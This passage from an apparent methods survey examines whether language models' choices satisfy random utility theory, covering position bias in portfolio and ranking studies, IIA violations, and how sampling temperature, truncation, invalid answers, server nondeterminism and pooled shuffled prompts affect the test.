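Nine of the twelve models gave the favoured letter in at least 95% of their answers. The favoured letter can differ between portfolios, because the index doesn't account for the direction of the gap.

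Sampling error lowers some of these figures, but it cannot explain values below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster could not read the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they sent each placebo prompt 20 times and counted how often the model chose each letter. A model with no bias would rarely split its 20 answers exactly ten to ten, so its index would average about 0.82 instead of 1.

A different problem affects the larger Llama model, which put about a quarter of its first-token probability on tokens other than A and B. The index leaves these tokens out, so 0.269 describes only the remaining three quarters of that probability.

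### When the options differ

An investor loses nothing by favoring one of two identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster presented each menu in two versions to test whether order also matters when the portfolios differ. The mirrored version swaps the two portfolios, so the one called A becomes B.

They used the two versions to separate the effect of position from the preference between the portfolios. If g is the A-minus-B gap in the original prompt and g′ is the gap in the mirrored one, the corrected gap is

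(g − g′) / 2.

An advantage for the first position raises the score of A in both versions, so the subtraction cancels it. The subtraction preserves the difference in value between the portfolios because that difference changes sign when they swap places.

Suppose g is 3 when portfolio a comes first, and g′ is 1 when portfolio b comes first. The corrected gap is 1 in favour of a, and the advantage of the first position is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The model picks a 95% of the time when a comes first, but only 27% of the time when a comes second. A corrected gap of 1 corresponds to picking a 73% of the time, a rate the model doesn't show in either order.

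The correction assumes that position adds the same amount to A's score in both versions. This would be wrong if, for instance, a model weighed risk more heavily for whichever portfolio it read first. The two gaps cannot be used to test this assumption, because any two numbers can be split into half their difference and half their sum.

Buchanan and Foster also counted how often a model favoured the same position in both versions, so that the order decided which portfolio came out ahead. They did this for the seven open-weight models and three kinds of menu, with 1,260 mirrored pairs of each kind:

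- When one portfolio had a higher return and less risk, order decided none of the choices.
- When the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier, order decided 14%.
- When the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model, according to its estimated preferences, order decided 42%.

These counts, from the paper's appendix, show that order decided about one in seven choices between portfolios that differed in return and risk. This contradicts the main text, which states that position bias appears only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence.

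The placebo results poorly predict which models have this problem. Gemma 4 had an index of 0.000 on identical portfolios, but order decided only 4% of its choices between risk and return. Order decided 14% of these choices for the smaller Llama model, which had the best index. Gemma 4 has much stronger preferences between portfolios, which usually outweigh the effect of position.

Buchanan and Foster estimated the average advantage of the first position and how much a model's score rises with each percentage point of expected return. Dividing the first estimate by the second converts the advantage into percentage points of return. Leaving risk aside, coming first was worth about 4.5 points for the smaller Llama model and 2.2 points for Qwen 3 (14B). For Gemma 4, coming second was worth 0.4 points.

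These averages depend on the menus in the study. On the main set of menus, the 8B version of Qwen 3 favoured the first position by 0.30 logit scores. Buchanan and Foster then drew ten random samples of menus from the same grid of portfolios, and the model favoured the second position in all ten, by about 1 on average. A position effect measured on one set of menus may therefore differ in size, or even direction, on another.

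### An option that misses the deadline

The order of the options did not decide any of the portfolio choices in which one option was better on both counts. But having a better option can protect a model from order effects only if the model identifies it as better.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000 to $500,000) in ten years. Some prompts also set a deadline of one to five years. In those prompts, only the six-month option pays out in time, so choosing the larger sum makes no sense, however patient the model is.

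Given a deadline, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, still chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced this near-even split to the order of the options rather than to indecision. If each option comes first in half the prompts, a model that always picks the first one will choose the larger sum half the time. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B's choices were stable when the options swapped places. One plausible explanation is that the model had a clear preference between the two sums but failed to apply the deadline, and so chose by position.

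The researchers gave the same 960 prompts to 29 other models. Only the leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models, chose the six-month option in 95–100% of the cases where no other option could meet the deadline. But the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

### Adding a worse option

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the models' preferences were consistent across menus. All twelve models satisfied *monotonicity* perfectly, meaning they were more likely to choose a portfolio whenever it had a higher return and less risk than the other. They were also nearly always transitive. A model that usually chose a over b and b over c also usually chose a over c in 86% of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 95% for every other model.

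These results use the corrected gaps, so they describe each model's preferences with the effect of order removed. Monotonicity would hold for the open-weight models even without the correction, since order never changed their choice on the menus that test it. Transitivity might be lower in a study that used only one order, because position could change the choice in some of the closer comparisons.

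The models did worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the rule that the odds between two alternatives do not depend on the rest of the menu. Buchanan and Foster took pairs of portfolios and added a third with a lower return and more risk than either. They scored the change in the log-odds between the original two with the same formula as before. The scores range from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama model. If every comparison had shifted equally, these scores would mean that the third portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and about 1.2 for the smaller Llama model.

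IIA holds in the logit model that Buchanan and Foster use, but not in every RUM, as the earlier example of a watch in two colours showed. A low IIA score therefore does not by itself refute a RUM, even though they describe IIA as a consequence of random utility.

Their menus could still provide a stricter test, because nobody should want the third portfolio, c. When c joins the menu, the combined probability of a and b falls by exactly p(c|abc). Under regularity, neither probability can rise, so neither can fall by more than p(c|abc). If a model chooses a from ab 60% of the time and c from abc only 1% of the time, then under a RUM it must choose a from abc between 59% and 60% of the time.

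The IIA score measures changes in log-odds, so it can't show whether a model meets this requirement. Suppose a model never chooses c, and adding c lowers the log-odds of a against b by 2.7. If the log-odds fall from 8 to 5.3, the probability of b rises from 0.03% to 0.5%, which violates regularity by half a percentage point. If they fall from 1.35 to −1.35, the probability rises from 21% to 79%, a violation of 58 points. The IIA score is about 0.13 in both cases.

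Gemma 4's low score may be partly due to strong preferences, since stronger preferences mean larger log-odds, which have more room to shift. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of the smaller Llama model to have the same risk attitude at different strengths, the IIA score fell from 0.95 for the weakest version to 0.50 for the strongest.

They also suggest that position bias and IIA failures are closely related, because models with a severe bias have the largest violations, but the table supports this only weakly. The reflexivity and IIA scores correlate at about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has one of the worst reflexivity scores and one of the best IIA scores, while Gemma 2 is nearly the reverse.

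### Longer lists

With more than two options, order can affect a choice in many more ways. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) studied models that rank films or books for a particular user. They gave three small open-weight models the same 25 items in 20 different orders. They read each ranking directly from the model's probabilities, so sampling could not cause differences between rankings.

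They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average ranged from 0.58 to 0.70 across the models and datasets, so shuffling the input reversed an average of 15% to 21% of the pairs.

Bito and colleagues also measure how much the preference between two items changes with their places in the list. They divide the list into regions, such as the beginning, middle and end, and find the two arrangements in which the preference differs most. The average difference was between 0.39 and 0.54. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of position. With three regions there are nine arrangements, so 20 shuffles provide only about two observations of each, and the largest difference among nine rough estimates will often be large by chance.

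The direction of the bias also differed from that in the portfolio study. Llama 3.2 (3B) was less likely to put an item in its top five if the item came early in the input, whereas both Llama 3.1 models favoured the first of two portfolios. A tester therefore can't assume that models generally favour whatever comes first.

Even when each position wins equally often, order may still affect a model's choices. Bito and colleagues tried a correction method called STELLA, which made items from different positions more equally likely to reach the top five. But the rankings became far less consistent, with a tau below 0.13 for every model. For example, a model could always pick the first item from a list of films and the last from a list of books. Given equal numbers of both lists, it would pick the first and last positions equally often, although order would determine every choice.

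Another method is to ask the model for the best item, remove it, shuffle the rest and repeat. This raised tau considerably, to between 0.76 and 0.83, but sorting 25 items required 25 passes through the model instead of one.

### Labels

In the portfolio study, the label A always came first. Moving a portfolio to second place therefore also changed its letter, so the bias could come from the letter, the position or both. Separating the two effects would require prompts that list B before A.

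The available evidence suggests that position affects choices more than labels do. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference in their results. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe label format as "effectively inert" in Qwen3-4B, whose choices depended heavily on position. These results do not show that labels which hint at quality, such as "gold" and "bronze", also have little effect.

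### Wording and layout

Buchanan and Foster repeated their experiment on the open-weight models with two other prompts. One used a compact layout, such as "A: expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%." The other kept full sentences but replaced some words, for example "choose" with "select". The compact prompt also dropped some of the original wording, so its results do not show the effect of layout alone.

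The compact and reworded prompts both changed the size of the position bias. Gemma 2's reflexivity index fell from 0.80 with the original prompt to 0.49 with the compact one and 0.17 with the reworded one. Ministral 3's index rose from 0.09 with the original prompt to 0.72 with the compact one and 0.29 with the reworded one. Order and wording therefore interact, so testers can't assume that an order effect measured under one wording will hold under another.

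The prompts also changed the models' apparent attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio at

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent. A larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. With the original prompt, the twelve models' estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. The smaller Llama model covered almost as wide a range by itself: its β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with the reworded one and 0.0002 with the compact one. Gemma 4 was much more stable, with values between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

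The Llama model's choices change less across prompts than the sixty-fold change in its estimated β suggests. One example is a choice between a safe portfolio, with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one, with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 50%. The fitted formulas predict that the model would choose the safe portfolio 65% of the time with the original prompt, 56% with the reworded one and 47% with the compact one. The difference of 18 percentage points is substantial, but the model's weak preferences keep its choices fairly close to 50/50 whatever the value of β.

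Film preferences appear to depend much less on small changes in wording. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had models choose between pairs of films from a set of 200 and combined the choices into a ranking. They tested three similar questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen2.5-Plus: which film the model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. For each model, the average correlation between the rankings from the three questions was between 0.84 and 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

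Even these small differences may have little to do with wording, because the three questions produced rankings about as similar as repeated runs of a single question. When Jee and Shaw ran the same question five times, the average correlation between runs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models in their full study. Some variation was inevitable because each run used a different selection of film pairs.

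In a fourth question, Jee and Shaw asked the model which film it would recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.31 with those from the other questions. Jee and Shaw expected this and included the question as a contrast. As with the couriers, asking for a recommendation poses a different choice problem, so the low correlation is not a failure of framing invariance.

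The high correlations are also compatible with some framing effects. Jee and Shaw randomised the order of the two films in every prompt, so their rankings average over any position effect. And two rankings of 200 films can be very similar even if a change in wording reverses many choices between films ranked close together.

### Reasoning and training

Most of the models with large order effects answered immediately, and models that reason before answering may behave differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles, asking each question ten times. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made nearly the same choices whichever gamble came first, while order strongly affected conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

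Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to "gain/loss framing", but their test does not measure framing invariance because it compares choices from menus with different outcomes. One version of a question offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain gain of $3,500. The other offers an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500.

This test counts a model as consistent if its choice reverses when the gains become losses. A model that always maximises expected money does this: it takes the gamble in the first version, which is worth $4,000 on average, and the certain loss in the second. But someone who dislikes risk could sensibly prefer the certain amount both times, and would get the lowest score for consistency. The result therefore shows that reasoning models choose as if they were risk-neutral, but not that their choices are unaffected by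 how a prompt describes the same outcomes.

The result for order is more relevant, but it comes from only three pairs of gambles, and a model can calculate the answer to each. In one pair, the expected values were 33 and 32.64. A model that does the arithmetic will always pick the higher one, wherever it appears in the prompt, even though the two gambles are worth almost the same. A model can't calculate which of two good films is better, so reasoning models might show larger order effects when the choice is a matter of taste.

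Simply asking a model to reason does not have the same effect. Buchanan and Foster told four of the open-weight models they tested to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio. The position effect grew in all four, and in Qwen 3 (8B) it also changed direction. In the smaller Llama model, the advantage of the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logit scores. Its preferences between portfolios also became stronger, but not enough to compensate, so coming first was now worth about 14 percentage points of expected return, up from 4.5.

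The two studies may disagree because of how the models learned to reason. Ge and colleagues compared open-weight models with versions of the same models that had extra training in mathematical reasoning, and found that this training explained the difference between the two groups. Buchanan and Foster changed only the prompt. The tasks also differed, since no calculation can determine how much risk an investor should accept.

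Some changes in the prompt also affected reasoning models. Ge and colleagues asked for the choice alone, or with either a one-sentence or a brief mathematical explanation. Two of the open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think, changed their choices considerably when the prompt asked for the mathematical explanation.

Developers can also train a model to ignore order. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama model on portfolio choices and penalised it for favouring either letter on placebo menus or for changing its preference when two portfolios swapped places. On new portfolio menus, its reflexivity index rose from 0.84 to 0.99. When they trained a model to be nearly risk-neutral without these penalties, its index was 0.61, so teaching it which portfolios to prefer did not remove the position bias.

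## Do sampling settings change what is being tested?

When two answers' logit scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2. The model computes the same scores in all three cases. But a random utility test uses choice probabilities, so a tester can change its result by changing the temperature, without changing the couriers or watches on the menu.

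### Why one prompt always fits

Write u_i for the logit score of token i and τ for the temperature. Software turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* rule:

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ).

Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly the logit model of choice. The same probabilities arise if every token gets a random utility

U_i = u_i + τε_i

and the token with the highest utility wins. The ε_i are independent draws from a standard *Gumbel distribution*, for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). One way to see the equivalence is to turn the contest into a race:

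1. Dividing every utility by τ doesn't change the winner, so compare u_i/τ + ε_i.
2. The largest of these sums belongs to the token with the smallest value of e^(−u_i/τ) · e^(−ε_i).
3. If ε_i has a Gumbel distribution, e^(−ε_i) has an exponential distribution, the standard model of a waiting time. The product in step 2 is then a waiting time with rate e^(u_i/τ).
4. Among independent exponential waiting times, each one ends first with a probability equal to its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That is the softmax rule.

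Each draw of the sampling noise ranks all the tokens, so repeated answers to one prompt always fit a random utility model, as do the choice shares from any single menu.

The equivalence implies nothing about consistency across menus, because the model computes new scores for every prompt. The token "1" may stand for courier a in one prompt and courier b in the next, and adding courier c may change the scores of both. Buchanan and Foster describe text generation in models as "isomorphic to the random utility model", but they treat consistency across prompts as an empirical question.

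To learn anything about the model from this test, the tester has to send a separate prompt for each menu. If the tester instead lists all 18 watches in one prompt, reads the 18 scores, and calculates the choice from each smaller menu by leaving out the other watches' scores, the results will satisfy IIA and every Block–Marschak inequality, even if the scores are random numbers.

### Heating a cycle until it passes

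Suppose a model favours courier a over b, b over c, and c over a, with a logit gap of 1 in each pair's prompt. At sampling temperature τ, it picks the favoured courier with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/τ)). For three alternatives, a random utility model requires p(a over b) + p(b over c) + p(c over a) to lie between 1 and 2.

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured courier | Sum of the three | Fits a RUM? |
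|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 2.64 | No |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.19 | No |
| 1.5 | 0.661 | 1.98 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.622 | 1.87 | Yes |
| Very high | close to 0.5 | close to 1.5 | Yes |

The sum reaches its limit of 2 when each probability is 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. The odds are e^(1/τ), so the threshold is τ = 1/ln 2, about 1.44. For a cycle with gaps of g instead of 1, the threshold is g/ln 2.

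In practice, the violation becomes hard to detect slightly before the temperature is high enough to remove it. At a temperature of 1.4, the sum is 2.014. With 2,000 answers per pair, its standard error is about 0.018, so the excess of 0.014 over the bound of 2 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

At temperature 1.5, a RUM fits the choices by giving a probability of about 0.327 to each of the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, and about 0.006 to each of the other three. The language model's scores form the same cycle at every temperature, so this fit doesn't show that the model switches between these rankings.

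A tester who can read the scores can look for the cycle directly. If each courier had a fixed value, the gap between a and c would equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. Here the gap between a and c should be 2 in favour of a, but it is 1 in favour of c. Temperature doesn't affect this comparison. But it tests the stricter logit model, so failing it does not rule out a RUM.

Lowering the temperature can also remove a violation. Suppose a leads b by 2.2, b leads c by 2.2, and a leads c by only 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the sum is 2.28, which breaks the condition. Lowering the temperature to 0.02 reduces the sum to 2.007, a violation too small for most studies to detect. At a temperature of exactly 0, the sum is 2 and the choices fit a RUM. Raising the temperature to 2 also removes the violation, since the sum falls to 1.99.

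### The two extremes

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so every choice probability is 0 or 1. A mixture of rankings can make a choice certain only if every ranking in the mixture produces that choice, so any one of those rankings would explain all the data by itself. The random utility test therefore becomes a test of whether a single strict ranking fits every choice.

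This version of the test ignores the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 10. In principle, repeating a prompt also adds no information, and the bootstrap shows no variation because resampling 2,000 identical answers always gives the same 2,000 answers.

At very high temperatures, the model chooses almost uniformly among the valid answers. A RUM in which every ranking is equally likely produces uniform choice, which satisfies all the Block–Marschak inequalities strictly. Probabilities close enough to uniform therefore satisfy them too. So for any finite scores, however incoherent, the choice probabilities among valid answers fit a RUM once the temperature is high enough.

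No temperature is neutral between these extremes. Buchanan and Foster use a temperature of 1 because it keeps the scores on their original scale, but that scale differs between models. An extra percentage point of expected return moves Gemma 4's scores nearly forty times as much as the smaller Llama model's, so the same temperature makes Llama's choices far noisier.

This complicates comparisons between language models. Chang and colleagues measure how far a language model departs from stochastic rationality by its distance from the nearest RUM. One language model can be closer to a RUM than another because its scores are more consistent, or merely because its probabilities are flatter.

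The best setting depends on the claim being tested. To find out how a shopping agent will behave, a tester should use the temperature the agent runs at. To test a claim about the scores, the tester can read them once and calculate the result at many temperatures without further prompts.

### Truncated choices

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. In *top-p sampling*, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

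Truncation can create a regularity violation even when the model's scores are consistent. Suppose couriers a, b and c have fixed weights of 88, 8 and 4, and the model chooses in proportion to the weights. Without truncation, it picks b 8.3% of the time from the menu {a, b} and 8% of the time from {a, b, c}, which is consistent with regularity.

With top-p set to 0.9, the software drops b in the prompt for ab, because courier a has a probability of 91.7% and reaches the threshold alone. In the prompt for abc, a has only 88%, so the software keeps b as well and drops c. The model then picks b 8.3% of the time from abc but never from ab. Adding courier c, which the model never picks, has raised the probability of b, which violates regularity.

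Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1, which keeps every token, because truncation would break the equivalence between softmax and the logit model. A tester who can't turn truncation off is testing the model and the truncation rule together.

### Answers outside the menu

Softmax gives some probability to every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that name no alternative. Raising the temperature typically increases the share that goes to those tokens. Suppose the valid answers "1" and "2" have scores of 20 and 19, and 100,000 other tokens have scores of 0. The model gives a valid answer 99.98% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 90% at 1.5, and only 26% at 2. A tester who raises the temperature to make the choice probabilities more even may therefore have to discard most of the data.

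If answers are single tokens, discarding invalid ones only reduces the sample size, because removing tokens from a softmax does not change the odds between the remaining tokens.

Longer replies are riskier because the chance of an invalid answer can depend on what the model was about to choose. Suppose a model would pick a from ab 60% of the time, and would pick a, b and c from abc 55%, 35% and 10% of the time. These probabilities satisfy regularity. But suppose that in half the cases where it would pick b from abc, it writes a paragraph about punctuality instead of a number. Dropping the invalid replies leaves 55% for a, 17.5% for b and 10% for c, so a's share of the valid answers is 67%. This is higher than its 60% share from ab, so the filtered data violate regularity.

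Asking again until the model gives a valid answer produces the same shares as discarding invalid answers. The tester could instead count "no valid answer" as an alternative on every menu. In this example, adding c to the menu raises the probability of that alternative from 0 to 17.5%, which also violates regularity.

Whether that violation matters depends on why the answers were invalid. A refusal might be a real choice to take none of the couriers, just as a shopper facing too many options might buy nothing, whereas a stray paragraph is a failure to follow the format. The tester should report invalid answers separately for each menu and check whether the conclusion holds under both treatments. The instructions in Chang and colleagues' watch study reduce the problem, but they also make it impossible to choose none of the options.

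### Reasoning before the answer

Temperature simply rescales the gap between two alternatives only if each alternative has one token. Some models have several tokens for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space before it. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of these tokens. Suppose courier a has two such tokens with scores of 1 each, while courier b has one token with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, courier a gets 55% of the choices. At 0, the software picks the highest-scoring token, so courier b is chosen every time.

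Reasoning creates the same problem on a much larger scale. If a model writes out its thoughts first, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) · P(a|r),

where the sum runs over every text r that the model might write before answering. Temperature affects each token of r as well as the final answer. By the time the model reaches the answer, the reasoning may have made the choice nearly certain, so most of the randomness lies in which reasoning it wrote.

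At a temperature of 1, a model might begin its answer with one of four words. Three of them have a probability of 20% each and always lead to courier a. The fourth has a probability of 40% and always leads to courier b. The model therefore chooses courier a 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it chooses courier a only 43% of the time, and at 0 it always chooses courier b. A tester can't calculate how often the model chooses each courier at one temperature from how often it does so at another, although this is possible with single-token answers.

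A RUM may still describe such a model. If the model's reasoning sometimes starts from price and sometimes from punctuality, each kind of reasoning could correspond to a ranking of the couriers. But the mixture of rankings would have to stay the same for every menu, and adding a third courier with an unusual price might change it by leading the model to write about price more often.

Testers may also have little control over the settings. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because those models did not support a temperature of 0.

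### What does the randomness stand for?

When a tester sends the same prompt 2,000 times, the answers differ mainly because the software draws new random numbers, while the model's weights stay the same. If the model picks courier a in 60% of its answers, the other 40% need not mean that its preferences changed between runs. With single-token answers, the percentage depends on the temperature and the gap between the two options' scores.

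Reusens and colleagues use randomness in another sense. They created 480 hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, and paired them at random into 240 choices, so each room appeared only once. The models chose for a user at a temperature of 0, and the researchers fitted a logit model to the answers. Its random term represents variation across choices that the listed features don't explain, so even a deterministic model can look random in this sense.

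Their data could not reject a random utility model without further assumptions, because no room appears on two menus. The testable restrictions come from a formula that gives each feature the same weight in every choice. If the formula fails, the language model may be weighing features inconsistently, or it may just value a high floor more when the room has a harbour view.

The logit model can also fail when choices are perfectly orderly. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini-3.1-Pro always chose the cheaper room. Ranking the rooms by price explains every choice, but the logit model has no finite estimate because a larger weight on price always improves the fit.

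Reusens and colleagues also ran their experiment ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The models' estimated willingness to pay for each feature was broadly similar to that at 0, although Llama 3.3 70B varied more between runs than Gemini-3.1-Pro. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights, so rescaling both equally leaves it unchanged. But the same rescaling can change whether choices satisfy the random utility condition for pairs, as the courier cycle shows.

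Household data can look random even if each household has one fixed ranking, because rankings can differ between households. The probabilities then describe how common each ranking is. The equivalent for language models would be a set of simulated customers, each with a different background in the prompt. A RUM would then require the same mix of customers for every menu. If the combined choices fit a RUM, they could have come from a population with coherent rankings, but individual customers might still choose in cycles that cancel out when their choices are combined.

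### Are repeated choices independent?

The p-value of a random utility test usually relies on the answers to a menu being *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that no answer affects another and the probabilities stay the same throughout. Researchers have argued about whether this is true of human choices.

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between three pairs of gambles. In the first half of the session they always choose a over b, b over c and c over a. In the second half they reverse every choice. Each gamble in a pair is chosen half the time, so the three probabilities add up to 1.5, which is well within what a random utility model (RUM) allows. Yet this person chose in a cycle every time they went through the three pairs. The cycles don't show up in the percentages because the percentages combine answers from two different states of mind.

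*A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012) raised this problem for research by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who had used choice percentages to defend the view that people's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum counted how many answers changed between every two repetitions of the same questions. If preferences shift during the experiment, some pairs of repetitions should match closely while others differ a lot. He compared the variation in these counts with the variation after randomly shuffling the answers. He also tested whether repetitions further apart in time differed more. Eight of the 18 participants deviated significantly from independence.

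In Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), *Reply*, Regenwetter's group disputed Birnbaum's method. They ran an older test of independence on the same data, and the data passed. They also used simulations to argue that Birnbaum's tests have unknown false-alarm rates, which depend on the true choice probabilities and on how the researcher codes the answers. But passing a test on a small sample is weak evidence of independence, so their objection to his method does not resolve his underlying concern about independence.

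Someone testing a language model can avoid much of this problem by sending each prompt in a separate session, as Buchanan and Foster did. The model then has no record of its earlier answers, whereas people can't forget theirs on request. If a tester instead puts many questions into one conversation, the earlier choices become part of the later prompts, and the model may repeat them to stay consistent.

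### Changes on the server

Separate sessions prevent one answer from influencing the next, but they don't guarantee that the probabilities stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes how other people's requests can change a model's output even at temperature 0.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't observe.

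Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 replies were identical.

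The fix slows the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a program for running language models. These options mostly help testers who run open-weight models themselves, because customers of a commercial service can't choose its server software.

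Small rounding errors hardly matter for a one-token choice at a temperature of 1. A change of 0.01 in the gap between two scores moves the choice probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. At a temperature of 0, the same change can reverse a close choice. Long reasoning is also more sensitive to rounding errors, because one different token can change the rest of the text.

A tester should send the menus in random order so that a change in server load doesn't look like an effect of the menu.

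### Changes to the model

If a provider updates the model during a study, the change can also look like an effect of the menu. Suppose the old version picks courier a 40% of the time from ab and 35% from abc, while the new version picks it 60% and 50%. Both versions satisfy regularity. But if the tester collected the pairs before the update and the larger menus after it, a's share appears to rise from 40% to 50% when c is added, which violates regularity.

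Random order prevents this false rejection as long as every menu gets the same mix of answers from the two versions, because a mixture of two RUMs in fixed proportions is itself a RUM. But random order can also hide a real failure. If the versions choose in opposite cycles, their combined choices may fit a RUM even though neither version's choices do.

Exact version names reduce the risk. Buchanan and Foster list a dated identifier for GPT-4o, but they accessed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite under the name "gemini-flash-lite-latest". A name like that usually points to the newest version, so someone who repeats the experiment later may test a different model.

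The tester can also repeat a few prompts throughout the study to check whether the model's choice probabilities change. If a model picks each of two couriers about half the time, the percentage of answers favouring one courier should vary across blocks of 100 answers with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Much larger swings, or a lasting jump after a certain date, would suggest that the probabilities have changed. The tester can then analyse the periods separately, using the date, model name and settings saved with each reply.

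## What happens to the test when presentations are shuffled and pooled?

Testers often can't stop the order of a list from affecting a model's answers. They commonly shuffle the options before every request and count how often the model chooses each one, whatever its place in the list. The resulting frequencies are *pooled data*, because they combine answers from several frames.

Suppose that requests for menu A use frame f with probability w(f|A), and that under this frame the model chooses alternative x with probability p_f(x|A). The pooled probability of x is

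p̄(x|A) = Σ_f w(f|A) · p_f(x|A).

For example, if a model picks courier a 90% of the time when a comes first and 30% of the time when a comes second, and each order appears in half the requests, then p̄(a|ab) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60.

A test on pooled data checks whether p̄ fits a RUM. The result depends on both the model's choices under each frame and the weights w(f|A), which the tester's design sets. The courier examples that follow are invented to show what pooling can do.

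### Coherent frames with equal weights

If the choices under every frame fit a RUM, and each frame has the same weight in every menu, so that w(f|A) = w(f), then the pooled data also fit a RUM.

To prove this, let μ_f(r) be the probability of ranking r under frame f. For each frame, p_f(x|A) is the sum of μ_f(r) over the rankings that put x above the rest of A. Putting this into the pooling formula and adding up the frames first gives

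p̄(x|A) = Σ_r [ Σ_f w(f) · μ_f(r) ],

where r runs over the same rankings as before. The expression in brackets is a weighted average of probability distributions, so it is a probability distribution over rankings. It doesn't depend on A, so one distribution explains the choices from every menu.

The geometry leads to the same conclusion. Chang and colleagues define the set of probabilities that fit a RUM as the convex hull of the choice patterns that single rankings produce, so the set contains every weighted average of its points.

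Suppose a model always follows the ranking a > b > c when the prompt gives on-time rates, and always follows b > c > a when it gives late rates. The tester uses each wording for half the requests on every menu. In the pooled data, the model picks option a in half the requests on menus ab, ac and abc, and always picks b from bc. A RUM that gives probability 1/2 to each of the two rankings fits these numbers exactly.

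The pooled data pass the test even though the wording reversed the choice between a and b every time. A model that ignored the wording and switched between the two rankings at random would produce the same pooled data, so passing the test on pooled data is not evidence of framing invariance.

### Coherent frames with unequal weights

Now suppose the tester uses the late wording for every pair and the on-time wording for every menu of three. The same model never picks a from ab and always picks a from abc. This is the largest possible violation of regularity, even though the model follows one fixed ranking under each wording.

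Few testers would design a study like that, but milder versions can happen by accident, because each wording's weight in the pool depends on how many of its answers the tester keeps. Suppose the tester sends 1,000 requests in each wording for each menu, then discards half of the late-wording replies to the longer menu because they are invalid. The pair ab yields 1,000 answers for a and 1,000 for b. The menu abc yields 1,000 for a and only 500 for b, so a's share rises from 50% to 67%.

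The size of the error is easy to calculate for two frames, f and g, if adding c changes nothing within either of them. The pooled probability of a then changes by

(change in the weight of f) × (p_f − p_g),

where p_f and p_g are the probabilities of choosing a under each frame. Here the weight of the on-time wording rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the wording changes the probability of a from 0 to 1, so the error is 17 percentage points. If the wording changed the probability by only 10 points, the same imbalance would cause an error of less than 2 points.

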